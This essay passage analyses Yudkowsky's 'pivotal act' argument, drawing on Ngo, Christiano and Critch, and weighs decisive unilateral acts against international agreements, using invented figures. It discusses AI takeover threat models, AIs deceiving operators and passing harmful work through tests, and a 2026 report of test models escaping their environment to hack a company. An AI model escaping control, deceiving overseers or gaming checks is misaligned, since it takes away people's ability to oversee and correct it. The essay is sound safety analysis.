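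The definition also applies to each act separately, which can be misleading. Forty cards that each raised the chance of a red ace by one percentage point would together raise it from 50% to 90%, though none of them would be pivotal. A funder choosing between projects may well be right to look for one with a large effect of its own. But how capable an AI must be to make the world safe also depends on whether many smaller contributions could add up, which a definition can't settle.

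### Which features come from the deadline

Most of the leverage, speed and decisiveness in the argument would still be there if nanotechnology were impossible.

| Claim | Feature it brings in | Where the feature comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A few developers have dangerous AI for three months to two years | Speed: the act must take effect in that time | The deadline |
| 2. Many others follow, and any of them could kill everyone | Decisiveness: the act must work against all of them | The deadline |
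| 3. People cannot prevent this without such an AI | Leverage: a few must do what the many will not | A judgement about politics |
| 4. Only a very large act is enough | Leverage and decisiveness | The three claims above |
| 5. Any AI able to do it could kill everyone | Leverage and speed, now on the side of the danger | Partly nanotechnology, partly a general argument about powerful plans |
| 6. There are no retries | Low reversibility | Any fast route to catastrophe, including nanotechnology |

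The deadline calls for decisiveness because partial measures do badly against a danger like this, whatever technology is available. Suppose five other developers catch up, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of destroying the world (an invented figure). The chance that everyone survives one year is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the chance of surviving ten years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Permanently stopping four of the five would raise the ten-year figure to only 35%. Raising it to 90% would require cutting the total risk over the decade to what one developer poses in a single year.

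But the arithmetic is the same however the risk is reduced. One act could reduce it from fifty developer-years to one, and so could a series of inspections, export controls and treaties, if they worked and came in time. The deadline therefore supports the need for a decisive result, but not for a single act. Yudkowsky argues for a single act by claiming that people could not agree on the other measures or make them work.

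The deadline also requires much less speed than nanotechnology offers. If the machines had two years to grow from one to 69 billion, they could take about 20 days to double, roughly 1,700 times as long as the 1,000 seconds in Drexler's estimate. A much slower technology could meet the deadline if an AI could develop it quickly. Developing the technology in time is harder. If nanotechnology takes five years of laboratory work, the GPU plan misses its deadline, however quickly the finished machines copy themselves. The AI would have to be good enough to shorten those five years, so a short deadline tends to raise U.

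People could do some of the slower work before the window opens. Yudkowsky guessed that less than five years would pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world if someone turned it up. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a premise-by-premise version of the wider case, similarly says that humanity's destruction would very likely come within five years of the invention of AGI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people do, and plausibly within three months or a year. It attributes much of the technical and political difficulty to this time pressure. With decades, people could try various approaches, fail at some of them, and build political support for others.

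### Whether a weak act could be enough

The claim that any sufficient AI is dangerous is the one most closely tied to U and D. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky puts it as the claim that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something that people cannot already do without AI, that is easy enough for a passively safe AI, and that is powerful enough to keep anyone else's AGI from destroying the world a year later. He thinks nobody has found such an act because none exists, and he sees no reason why one should. The developers who must be stopped are roughly as capable as those trying to stop them. If people cannot solve the problem themselves, they need a system that can work out things they were not close to working out.

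Yudkowsky gave Ngo a deliberately silly example of a safe AI, a one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to save the world. Its output is a high-level plan and it could not hurt anyone, but it is useless because Ngo would still have to do all the difficult thinking. Yudkowsky thinks the danger depends on how hard a system has to work to find a plan, so it makes little difference whether the system acts on the plan or gives it to people to carry out.

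Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversation, tried to explain why. A plan that reliably steers history towards a narrow target has to keep working when it meets obstacles. He compared it to a laser that someone must refocus in fog and redirect around mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down or change its goal are also obstacles. Developers want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except these people, which Soares considered a very unnatural thing to ask for.

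This reasoning depends on the act being decisive, not on nanotechnology. If people can check a project every month and correct its course, the AI need not anticipate every obstacle itself. Soares expected this reply, and said that an AI and its human overseers, replanning together, would still have the dangerous property to the extent that their joint plan worked. That may be true of the group, but the AI alone might not have enough of the property to be dangerous, since people would supply some of the steering.

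A task that people cannot do may also be possible for an AI that isn't dangerous. AlphaFold 2 solved a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, and nobody thinks it could take over the world. Yudkowsky accepted that a similar system might be possible for nanotechnology. It would design nanomachines by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, without ever learning enough to understand the wider world with people in it. He called this one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance, but he did not expect it and thought it a mistake to rely on a particular miracle. His claim is therefore that the first AIs people manage to build that can carry out the act would probably be dangerous, not that every possible one would be.

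Ngo asked whether developers could train an AI to spend 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plans. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. Here the leverage of nanotechnology does contribute to the conclusion, because one good idea for killing people is enough when the AI is already designing machines that could do it. The same 1% would be alarming in an AI that could only draft inspection rules, but it might well do no lasting harm.

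Ngo suggested two other acts. AI might help monitor every AGI project so well that the United States and China could work on a joint one without fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might produce arguments and demonstrations frightening enough to make the main decision-makers slow AI down. Yudkowsky thought governments would never agree to strict enough monitoring, and that weaker monitoring would fail once the knowledge spread. He also thought an AI could produce such compelling arguments only through superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to make safe. Ngo had predicted that Yudkowsky would find both ideas too weak, partly because they disagreed about geopolitics, a disagreement they decided not to pursue. The claim that no weak act exists therefore rests partly on political judgements that neither of them defended in detail.

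Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the items on Yudkowsky's list in 2022. According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, the need for a pivotal act was one of the points they disagreed with most. They accepted that the period of acute danger has to end, but not that a few actors must end it with one discrete, unilateral action. One of them thought that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. (The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch have also argued for routes with many steps or many participants, Critch in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.)

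The team was more divided on whether a weak act could work. One member agreed that none could, if "pivotal act" means a discrete, powerful action that transforms the situation. Another thought there might be engineering solutions that don't need a highly general, goal-directed AI. Eight anonymous opinions from one team are not strong evidence about who is right, but they show that a specialist can accept Yudkowsky's claim for a sudden, decisive act while leaving open whether it holds for a slower strategy.

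### Ngo's objection to the framing

When Yudkowsky asked Ngo what positive knowledge, as opposed to ignorance, made him think alignment ought to be achievable, Ngo complained that the framing assumes doom. In a discussion of pivotal acts, an optimist has to name and defend a particular act, while a pessimist only has to find a flaw in it. Ngo had already said that his ideas about such acts were not very specific, and that he was unsure about the geopolitics and how long people would have. Someone can reasonably be that unsure and still think disaster is far from certain.

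Yudkowsky replied that many people are optimistic because they assume less dangerous uses of AGI would be enough to save the world. He considered this an important disagreement and offered to discuss it, but the two men agreed to keep to one line of discussion.

The reply is a good challenge to someone who thinks a modest use of AI will avert the disaster, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that disaster is the default. That person disputes the argument's second claim, that once many developers have powerful AI, one of them will destroy the world. If that claim is false, nobody has to name an act that would save the world.

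The result in the example with five developers depends heavily on the invented 10%. If each developer had a 0.1% chance per year of destroying the world, the chance of surviving the decade would be about 95% without any decisive act, and modest safety measures could improve it further. Ngo is right that the framing does not establish which of these worlds we live in. Yudkowsky argues separately for the more dangerous one, citing the spread of chips and algorithms and the difficulty of alignment. Whether the framing is fair therefore depends on those arguments, because asking for a decisive act is reasonable if they are correct.

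### How much time one act would buy

Melting every GPU once would leave the chip factories, designs and engineers intact. People would start making more GPUs, and governments that had lost theirs would have strong reasons to hurry and to find whoever was responsible. Developers might also switch to other processors that the nanomachines had no instructions to attack. The act would delay AI development for roughly as long as it took to rebuild the GPUs or find a substitute.

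To gain more time, the operators would have to leave the machines in place to melt new GPUs as they appeared. The machines would have to recognise chips that did not exist when the AI designed the machines, and the same people would have to keep control of them for as long as the ban lasted. A failure in the sixth year could be as deadly as one on the first day. The operators might be able to recall the machines if they noticed a problem early, but then the outcome would depend on many later decisions as well as on the original act.

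*An artificially structured argument* presents a pivotal act as a way to gain as much time as researchers need to give an AI the full range of human values. This works only if the researchers eventually succeed and the group that controls the AI is willing to wait for them. Even with no rivals left, the group's members could quarrel, lose patience or lose power to people who want quicker results. The act is much less decisive if it only postpones the choice of what to do with AGI. Arbital still counts some temporary measures as pivotal, such as preventing hostile superintelligences for a limited time.

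The fifty software researchers would gain time without slowing their rivals. In three months they would do 125,000 years of work between them. For a ban on GPUs to allow as much work, it would have to last a long time and a great many people would have to work on alignment during it, for example 12,500 ordinary researchers for ten years. However, the fifty would still have to finish, and someone would have to put their solution to use, before another developer ran a dangerous AI.

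## How the three features change the estimate of required capability

Leverage, speed and decisiveness affect the estimate of required capability through five mechanisms. The table shows how each mechanism changes the minimum useful capability (U) and the minimum dangerous capability (D), compared with a case that lacks it.

| Mechanism | Feature behind it | Effect on U | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|
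| One system does all the planning at one moment | Decisiveness | Raises it | Little |
| Nobody can retry a failed step | Decisiveness and speed | Raises it | Raises it if people would notice a failed attack |
| The product copies itself | Leverage | Mixed: there is more to invent but less to organise | Lowers it, to U or below |
| Only complete success counts | Decisiveness | Raises it | None, because D already refers only to unrecoverable harm |
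| The rest of the world stays as it is | Speed | Raises it, because no other AI helps | Usually lowers it, because defences do not improve |

### Who plans the whole project

In the nanotechnology case, one AI works out the chemistry, designs the machines, plans how they will find chips and predicts what could go wrong, all before its operators release anything, so it needs all of these abilities at once. If several AIs and many people shared the work over ten years, each could lack most of the abilities, and they could postpone many decisions until they saw earlier results. Putting all the planning in one system therefore raises U. It has little effect on D, because an AI with the wrong aims can use whatever abilities it has, whether or not anyone asked it to plan alone.

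Paul Christiano applies this point to nanotechnology in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky had argued that developers can't teach an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it practise safe, cheap tasks millions of times. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overlooks the kind of system people will probably build. He expects early transformative AIs to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many people involved and later with more automation.

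One reply is that someone or something still has to plan the whole project. Fifty teams can each solve a chemical problem, but the factory will work only if the planner chose the right fifty problems and knows what to change when two solutions don't fit together. Human planners can attempt only projects that people are able to plan, while an AI planner may need much the same broad ability as the AI in the original example. A commenter on Christiano's essay interprets Yudkowsky as arguing something similar, that an AI trained on weak tasks will either be too weak to build nanotechnology or have learned something so general that it kills people when they ask it to try.

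The reply is only partly right. Companies make advanced computer chips that no employee could design and manufacture alone, because they divide the planning as well as the work. The AI that coordinates a project may therefore need much less ability than one that does everything. But as automation increases, people direct less of the work, and it becomes harder to say which system's ability to measure. A hundred narrow AIs with the same wrong aims might together be above D even if each were below it.

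### The cost of having no retries

Suppose a task has 50 steps, an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If the AI has only one pass, its chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Now suppose that someone detects every error and the AI can make up to three independent attempts at each step. A step fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens once in 8,000 times. With a success rate of p per attempt, k attempts and n steps, the chance of completing the task is

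P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

In this example, that gives about 99%. To do as well in one pass, the AI would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time, making one error in 8,000 steps instead of one in 20. Removing retries can therefore greatly raise U without making any single step harder.

The improvement depends on detecting the errors, making independent attempts, and being able to repeat every step. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, again with invented figures.

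| Change to the version with three attempts | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No change | 99% |
| The check misses one error in ten | 77% |
| At each step, there is a 1% chance that the AI will fail however often it tries | 60% |
| Ten of the 50 steps allow only one attempt | 60% |

All three problems could arise in nanotechnology. A part with a hidden defect might pass its test and fail later. A mistaken belief about how two surfaces react would spoil every attempt that relied on it. If the first release of self-copying machines into the open air goes wrong, nobody can repeat it.

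The errors in the example come from a lack of ability, but the concern on the first critical try is that the AI has the wrong aims. Such an AI might try to make harmful work pass its tests on every attempt, so the errors would be neither independent nor easy to detect. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as if they could learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Earlier failures may well teach people how to build better checks, but retries during the dangerous task itself are much less useful.

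The same calculation applies to an AI planning an attack. If its plan had 50 steps and people would shut it down after one error, it would succeed about 8% of the time at 95% reliability per step, so it would need to be more capable to be confident of success. (It might get another chance if its operators mistook a failed attack for an ordinary fault.) But people would call an attack dangerous at a much lower chance of success than they would demand of a rescue. An 8% chance of killing everyone is a very good reason not to run the AI, even though a rescue plan with the same chance of success would be a poor one. This difference alone could put U above D, even if the two plans were equally difficult.

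The tasks that real AI agents sometimes complete can be much longer than those they complete reliably. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. METR had too little data to make confident estimates for higher success rates, such as 95%.

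In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that such results arise because a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, with a constant risk of failure throughout. His model predicts that the tasks an AI completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. By the same formula, the tasks it completes 99% of the time would be about 1/69 as long. An AI that completed half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes.

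Ord has since changed his view, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. The paper argues that the data cannot establish this. Agents tend to fail hard tasks early, which makes the average risk seem to fall even if it stays constant within each task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk accelerates during long runs. The fixed 95% in the illustration is therefore a simplification, and a different pattern of errors could make the effect of retries larger or smaller.

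### Dangerous products and partial success

A machine that can survive in the open air and copy itself would need few further changes to attack people instead of chips, which keeps D at or below U. Most products can't be turned into weapons so easily. Someone who steals ten thousand doses of a vaccine gains very little they could use as a weapon. The knowledge behind the vaccine may be more dangerous, so an assessment still has to cover the skill as well as the product.

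A yes-or-no result also raises U. If success means stopping every rival project, an AI that only makes each project somewhat safer counts as achieving nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world faces a 5% risk of destruction each year, and an AI helps people make five improvements that each remove a tenth of the remaining annual risk. The chance of surviving ten years rises from 60% to 74%. None of the five improvements would be close to pivotal, and each might require much less ability than a decisive act.

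Christiano argues more generally that aligned AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the danger of other AIs. They could also use up resources and opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He thinks the total risk could fall a great deal without any single pivotal act. The argument works only if the improvements add up fast enough. If the risk started at 50% a year, for example, the same five improvements would leave only about a 3% chance of surviving the decade.

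### What else would have changed by then

If an act takes only a few days, it is reasonable to assume that everyone else stays much as they were when it began. The nanotechnology story usually includes the further assumption that the AI begins in a world like today's. Its operators then have no other advanced AIs to help them, which raises U. A hostile AI also faces no defences built with the help of other advanced AIs, which lowers D.

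Christiano thinks nanotechnology is very unlikely to be first built in this scenario. He expects that before an AI could use it to overpower people decisively, other AIs will have either killed everyone in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. He also points out that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so an AI that can develop nanotechnology should come after AIs that can do something slightly less impressive.

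His two possibilities affect the estimate differently. If weaker AIs have already transformed research, people may have much better defences and need less from the next AI, so D rises and U falls. But if a weaker AI could kill everyone by some more ordinary method, D is lower than the nanotechnology story suggests. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky's stories often involve an AI far smarter than it would need to be to kill people, and thought they should be about the first AI powerful enough to attempt it. The commenter is right, but this change could make the situation look worse.

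The time between these stages matters as well. Christiano expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, rather than decades, of first feeling a large impact from AI, and he sees a real chance that it will take only months. A few months might be enough to develop a new research tool but not to equip every country with defences. Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps in capability, which would leave even less time for weaker systems to change anything. Both agree that an AI with nanotechnology would be extremely dangerous, so their main disagreement about this mechanism is over what comes before such an AI.

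### The effect of a detailed story

How people judge stories may also influence the debate. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied the rule that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. They described Linda to 142 undergraduates as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

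The students might have thought the first option meant that Linda was not a feminist. To test this, the psychologists asked another 119 people to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read the first option that way. Even so, 82% rated the statement that she was a feminist bank teller as more likely.

An experiment with forecasters is closer to the AI case. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters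 a plausible cause for the suspension, which made the two events together seem more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

Asking for a count instead of a percentage can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, but only 25% did when the questions asked how many men out of 100. Tversky and Kahneman said they had constructed their problems to produce errors, so these rates don't measure how often people make the mistake in ordinary life.

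Each stage of the nanotechnology story gives a reason to expect the next, as in the scenario that misled people in Istanbul. Tversky and Kahneman add that people who use scenarios to judge probability tend to judge the success of a plan made of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. In the 50-step example, the whole plan is likely to fail even though every step is likely to succeed. Yudkowsky himself discussed these experiments in *Conjunction Fallacy*, warning that extra details can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable. He suggested that readers look at how many details their favourite futurist adds.

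None of this shows that the nanotechnology story is false, or even that people overestimate its probability. The experiments tested how likely people think an event is, not how capable an AI must be to cause it. The rule also helps Yudkowsky in one respect, because his broader claim that a sufficiently capable AI would have some way to kill everyone must be at least as probable as the claim that it could do so with nanomachines made from mail-order proteins. The same caution applies to optimists' detailed accounts of how AIs, inspectors and governments will gradually make the world safe.

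### The dispute about ticking bombs

Philosophers have had a similar argument about torture. Henry Shue gave an early version of the best-known example, in which a fanatic has hidden a nuclear bomb in Paris. There is no time to evacuate, and the only hope is to torture him until he reveals where the bomb is. Many people conclude that torture would be permissible in this case.

In the Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* (2009), the philosopher Fritz Allhoff lists what ticking-bomb stories treat as certain: the prisoner is a terrorist who knows where the bomb is, torture will make him reveal it, and the information will arrive in time. The stories also leave out any wider harm, such as the spread of torture to other cases. Allhoff counts Shue among the critics who think people should stop using these stories. Shue's article *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) is subtitled "Disposing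 of the Ticking Bomb".

The GPU example contains similar assumptions: that a rival will soon destroy the world, that melting the chips will stop it and no weaker measure will, that nobody will retaliate, and that the operators will not misuse the machines. A reader who accepts them may conclude that such an act is necessary, but most of the dispute is about whether to accept them.

Allhoff nevertheless defends the ticking-bomb example. He thinks that if the question is whether torture is ever permissible, replying that real cases are less certain misses the point. In his view, critics should instead ask anyone who uses the example how it bears on reality. That is a good answer in ethics, where people can assume the facts and ask what would be right. It works less well for AI, because the required capability is one of the facts in dispute, and anyone who assumes that no weaker measure will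 work has already assumed that U is high.

Jeff McMahan's criticism of the ticking-bomb story in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* may be more useful here. He argues that the story's enormous stakes mislead people about why torture might be permissible. He instead imagines a terrorist whose subordinates are torturing one innocent person in an unknown place. McMahan thinks torturing the terrorist to find the victim could still be permissible, even if it caused more suffering than it prevented. The justification would then be the terrorist's responsibility for the situation, and the number of lives at stake in the original story would have distracted people from it.

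### What an extreme case can prove

McMahan still thinks hypothetical cases are a respectable tool, because they can leave out the historical associations and irrelevant details that come with real events. A philosopher who wants to know whether intentions matter can invent two cases that differ only in intention, while such pairs almost never occur in history.

Part of this defence applies to the nanotechnology case. If an act is over before anyone can respond, we can ask what the AI is able to do without guessing whether governments would be competent. But the case makes leverage, speed and decisiveness all extreme, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Separating them requires other cases in which one is high and another is low, such as a security flaw for which people can write a fix quickly but must then install it on millions of machines.

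An extreme case can also prove that an AI could do at least a certain amount of harm. Yudkowsky's scenario with mail-order proteins would do so if the plan worked. Tversky and Kahneman warn about scenarios but accept that they can help to establish what is feasible and to set bounds on probabilities. This is the best reason to take the nanotechnology case seriously, and it holds even if the story is improbable.

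A lower bound on the harm an AI could do gives an upper limit on D. If an AI that scores 70 on the invented scale above could kill everyone with nanomachines, then D is at most 70. But the case sets no lower limit on U, because an easier act than melting the GPUs might be enough. Yudkowsky's general argument about the power needed to stop every rival might provide that limit. If it doesn't, people have to look for easier acts and find out how much ability each requires.

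## Preventing dangerous AI projects by agreement among many actors

Suppose governments and companies agree that nobody will build an AI able to destroy the world. This plan has the same aim as the GPU example, in which one group melts the chips, but almost everything else about it is different. They negotiate limits on training, inspect one another, punish cheating and revise the rules as the technology changes. The work takes years and needs the consent of many parties, any of which can later withdraw.

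An agreement among many actors is the closest comparison to the nanotechnology case because both plans have to stop a destructive AI. A vaccine may need a less capable AI simply because it doesn't have to do that. If an agreement needs a less capable AI than the nanomachines do, the reason can't be that its goal is more modest. However, the two plans differ in leverage, speed and decisiveness all at once, so comparing them tests only the combined effect of these features.

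In a comment on an essay by Andrew Critch, one reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. The extremes are someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement without anyone's cooperation, and a ruler whom the whole world obeyed, who could stop dangerous AI without any new technology. Realistic plans need some of both abilities. The GPU plan assumes very little political ability, which is one reason its minimum useful capability (U) is so high.

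### The case against acting alone

In 2022 Critch argued that AI companies should not plan to shut down their rivals by force, whether by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns against them or threatening them. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he would say that "the world" rather than "the group" lets them continue, because the first group can get help and doesn't have to stop everyone by itself.

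Critch expects a company to develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. The company could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders could help to bring in regulation. Yudkowsky's argument leaves little room for this, because it starts when a few developers already have an AI that could destroy the world.

Critch also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and it would struggle to cooperate with anyone else. As it grew, its employees would trust one another less. If it built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before their rivals could respond. Some employees would leave and reveal the plan, and rivals who learned of it would fear for their safety and race harder. If Critch is right, planning a decisive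 act could therefore shorten the deadline used to justify it.

He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that humanity may still need to change course sharply, but that many people and institutions could do it through many separate acts. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it might involve less extreme risks.

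In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano objects that a company strong enough to restrict powerful computers everywhere could also impose any other policy it liked. Existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively they would respond. He adds that nobody should prefer this route to ordinary political influence unless they are extremely confident that politics will fail.

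Christiano doesn't expect politics to go well. He says that stopping people from building powerful AI would require a kind of coordination that has often failed when the pressure to cheat was much weaker, and that the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence further. But he still gives such a policy better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. This is a problem for Yudkowsky only if the policy would work once governments adopted it. Someone could give a treaty a 10% chance of adoption and humanity a 1% chance of survival if they expected nine out of ten adopted treaties to fail.

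### What AI could contribute

An agreement leaves most of the work to people, but AI could help in several ways, and they require very different levels of ability.

An AI could help bring about such an agreement by providing evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that only a superhuman manipulator could produce compelling enough arguments, but a weaker AI could provide evidence by doing something alarming while people can still stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. Soon afterwards its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), though the models had not tried to persuade him of anything.

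If everyone survives a demonstration, it directly shows only what an AI below the minimum dangerous capability (D) can do, and people can disagree about what a stronger one would do. Christiano doubts there will be a strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI systems pose a meaningful risk to humanity's existence every year, and by then an agreement might come too late.

AI could also help with analysis, for example by comparing drafts of a treaty, looking for loopholes or estimating what a proposed limit would cost. Current systems can do some of this. Officials can check the results, and if they find a mistake later, they can usually correct it with a revision. The risk would grow if governments came to rely on AI advice without checking it, since an AI with the wrong aims could then influence many decisions without doing anything that looked like an attack.

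Verification is harder, because inspectors need to know where large collections of chips are and what those chips are doing. Sales records, electricity use and satellite images would help them find the chips, with little need for advanced AI. Finding out whether the chips are training a forbidden model is more difficult, because companies and armies will not want to show their rivals everything they run. AI might help engineers design equipment that reveals only whether a computation breaks the rules, and might then test the equipment by searching for ways to fool it. This work requires considerable skill in software and electronics, but not the ability to plan the whole agreement. Both sides could test the equipment for a long time before depending on it. However, if cheats have capable AIs of their own, the tools will have to keep improving, and U will rise with them.

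The most demanding contribution is to use up the opportunities a hostile AI would need, which Christiano calls "free energy". If well-behaved AIs already do most of the profitable work and guard most of the vulnerable systems, a hostile newcomer has less to seize. To do this, they would have to be nearly as good as the newcomer at tasks such as writing software, running factories and defending countries, which puts U close to D. One critic replied that even equal ability is not enough if attacking is easier than defending.

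Christiano's proposal may still work, because better defences can raise D. Suppose D is 60 on the invented scale, and people use AIs at 55 to strengthen the world's defences until D reaches 70. They can then use AIs at 65, which would previously have been dangerous, to raise D again. If the first round raises D only to 62 and the next AIs arrive at 65, the process fails. Its safety depends on defences improving faster than the most capable AIs, and on the AIs at each stage not sharing the same wrong aims.

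### Institutions and the last defector

Yudkowsky did not think Critch's plan for humanity to develop emergency hardware-destroying devices could happen. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he thought should be vastly simpler. In this research, scientists alter viruses or other organisms in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. They do this to understand and prepare for natural outbreaks, but an accident could cause an outbreak.

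The history of that research supports him in part. In 2014 the United States government paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza and two other viruses, but it lifted the pause in 2017. In 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions on federal funding. These measures applied only to one country's funding and fell far short of a worldwide ban, but they show that a government will sometimes restrict research to prevent an accident that has not yet happened.

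The comparison is less helpful for predicting what governments would do about AI. A ban on AI would require giving up much more, since companies and armies expect enormous benefits from AI. Governments might also fear AI, especially after a serious incident, much more than they have ever feared a few virology laboratories. Yudkowsky is right that a failure at an apparently easier task is bad news, but difficulty is only one influence on whether governments attempt a task.

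Yudkowsky also asked for details. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he wrote that he had used the example of burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". A slow political process can sound less frightening because nobody has said who would control its weapons, or how a world government that had them would stay friendly to its citizens. It is fair to ask for these details from anyone who claims that a shared process would be safer. One researcher who favours gradual approaches objected that people in 1800 could not have given a simple account of the year 2000, even if they had seen it in a crystal ball. That justifies some vagueness about the distant future, but anyone proposing an inspection system should still explain who would appoint the inspectors.

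The other difficulty is that every country has to comply. If nine countries obey an agreement and a tenth does not, the nine are still in danger from the tenth's AI, so by Yudkowsky's argument the agreement only delays the disaster.

How long it delays the disaster depends on what it covers. Suppose that a dangerous training run needs C chips today, that better algorithms halve this number every h years, and that inspectors can find any group using more than m chips. A hidden project then has to wait

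t = h × log₂(C / m)

years before it can succeed. If C is 100,000, m is 1,000 and h is one year (all invented figures), the wait is about 6.6 years. Finding every group with more than 100 chips would extend it to ten years. If the agreement also slowed research on algorithms, so that halving took three years, the wait with the original inspectors would be almost 20 years. Limits on chips alone therefore buy a fixed period, and the parties have to keep tightening them or restrict research as well.

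A unilateral act also has to deal with the last defector. One critic of pivotal acts gave the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Two governments appear to have created it, and it had a single, well-understood target, yet it destroyed perhaps only 10% of the centrifuges. A group trying to sabotage every AI project in the world would face many different systems, some disconnected from any network. The GPU example avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the nanomachines can find every chip.

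Yudkowsky and MIRI have since put more effort into politics. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He proposed a cap on the computing power anyone could use for training, which would be lowered as algorithms improved. He wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to stop anyone who defected. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and communication because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Its aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

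This change is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because that claim was only about what a passively safe AI could add to people's own efforts. People could negotiate and enforce a halt without using any AI, in which case U is effectively zero. They would instead need a great deal of political ability, which he had previously assumed they would lack. The halt would also be less gradual than the process Critch describes, since states would enforce it with overwhelming force. It would keep some of the decisiveness of the GPU example, but governments would make the decision.

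### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more signed over the following days. They asked the United States government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that no company or country was likely to slow down alone, because each is under intense competitive pressure not to.

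Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Critch had suggested that outsiders could help bring in regulation, but here the companies' own employees asked the government to act.

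But the signatories asked for the means to slow down, without saying that anyone should slow down now. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it showed people in the field that others also saw a possible need for coordination. He wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

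Two months later, on 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this. The leaders of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

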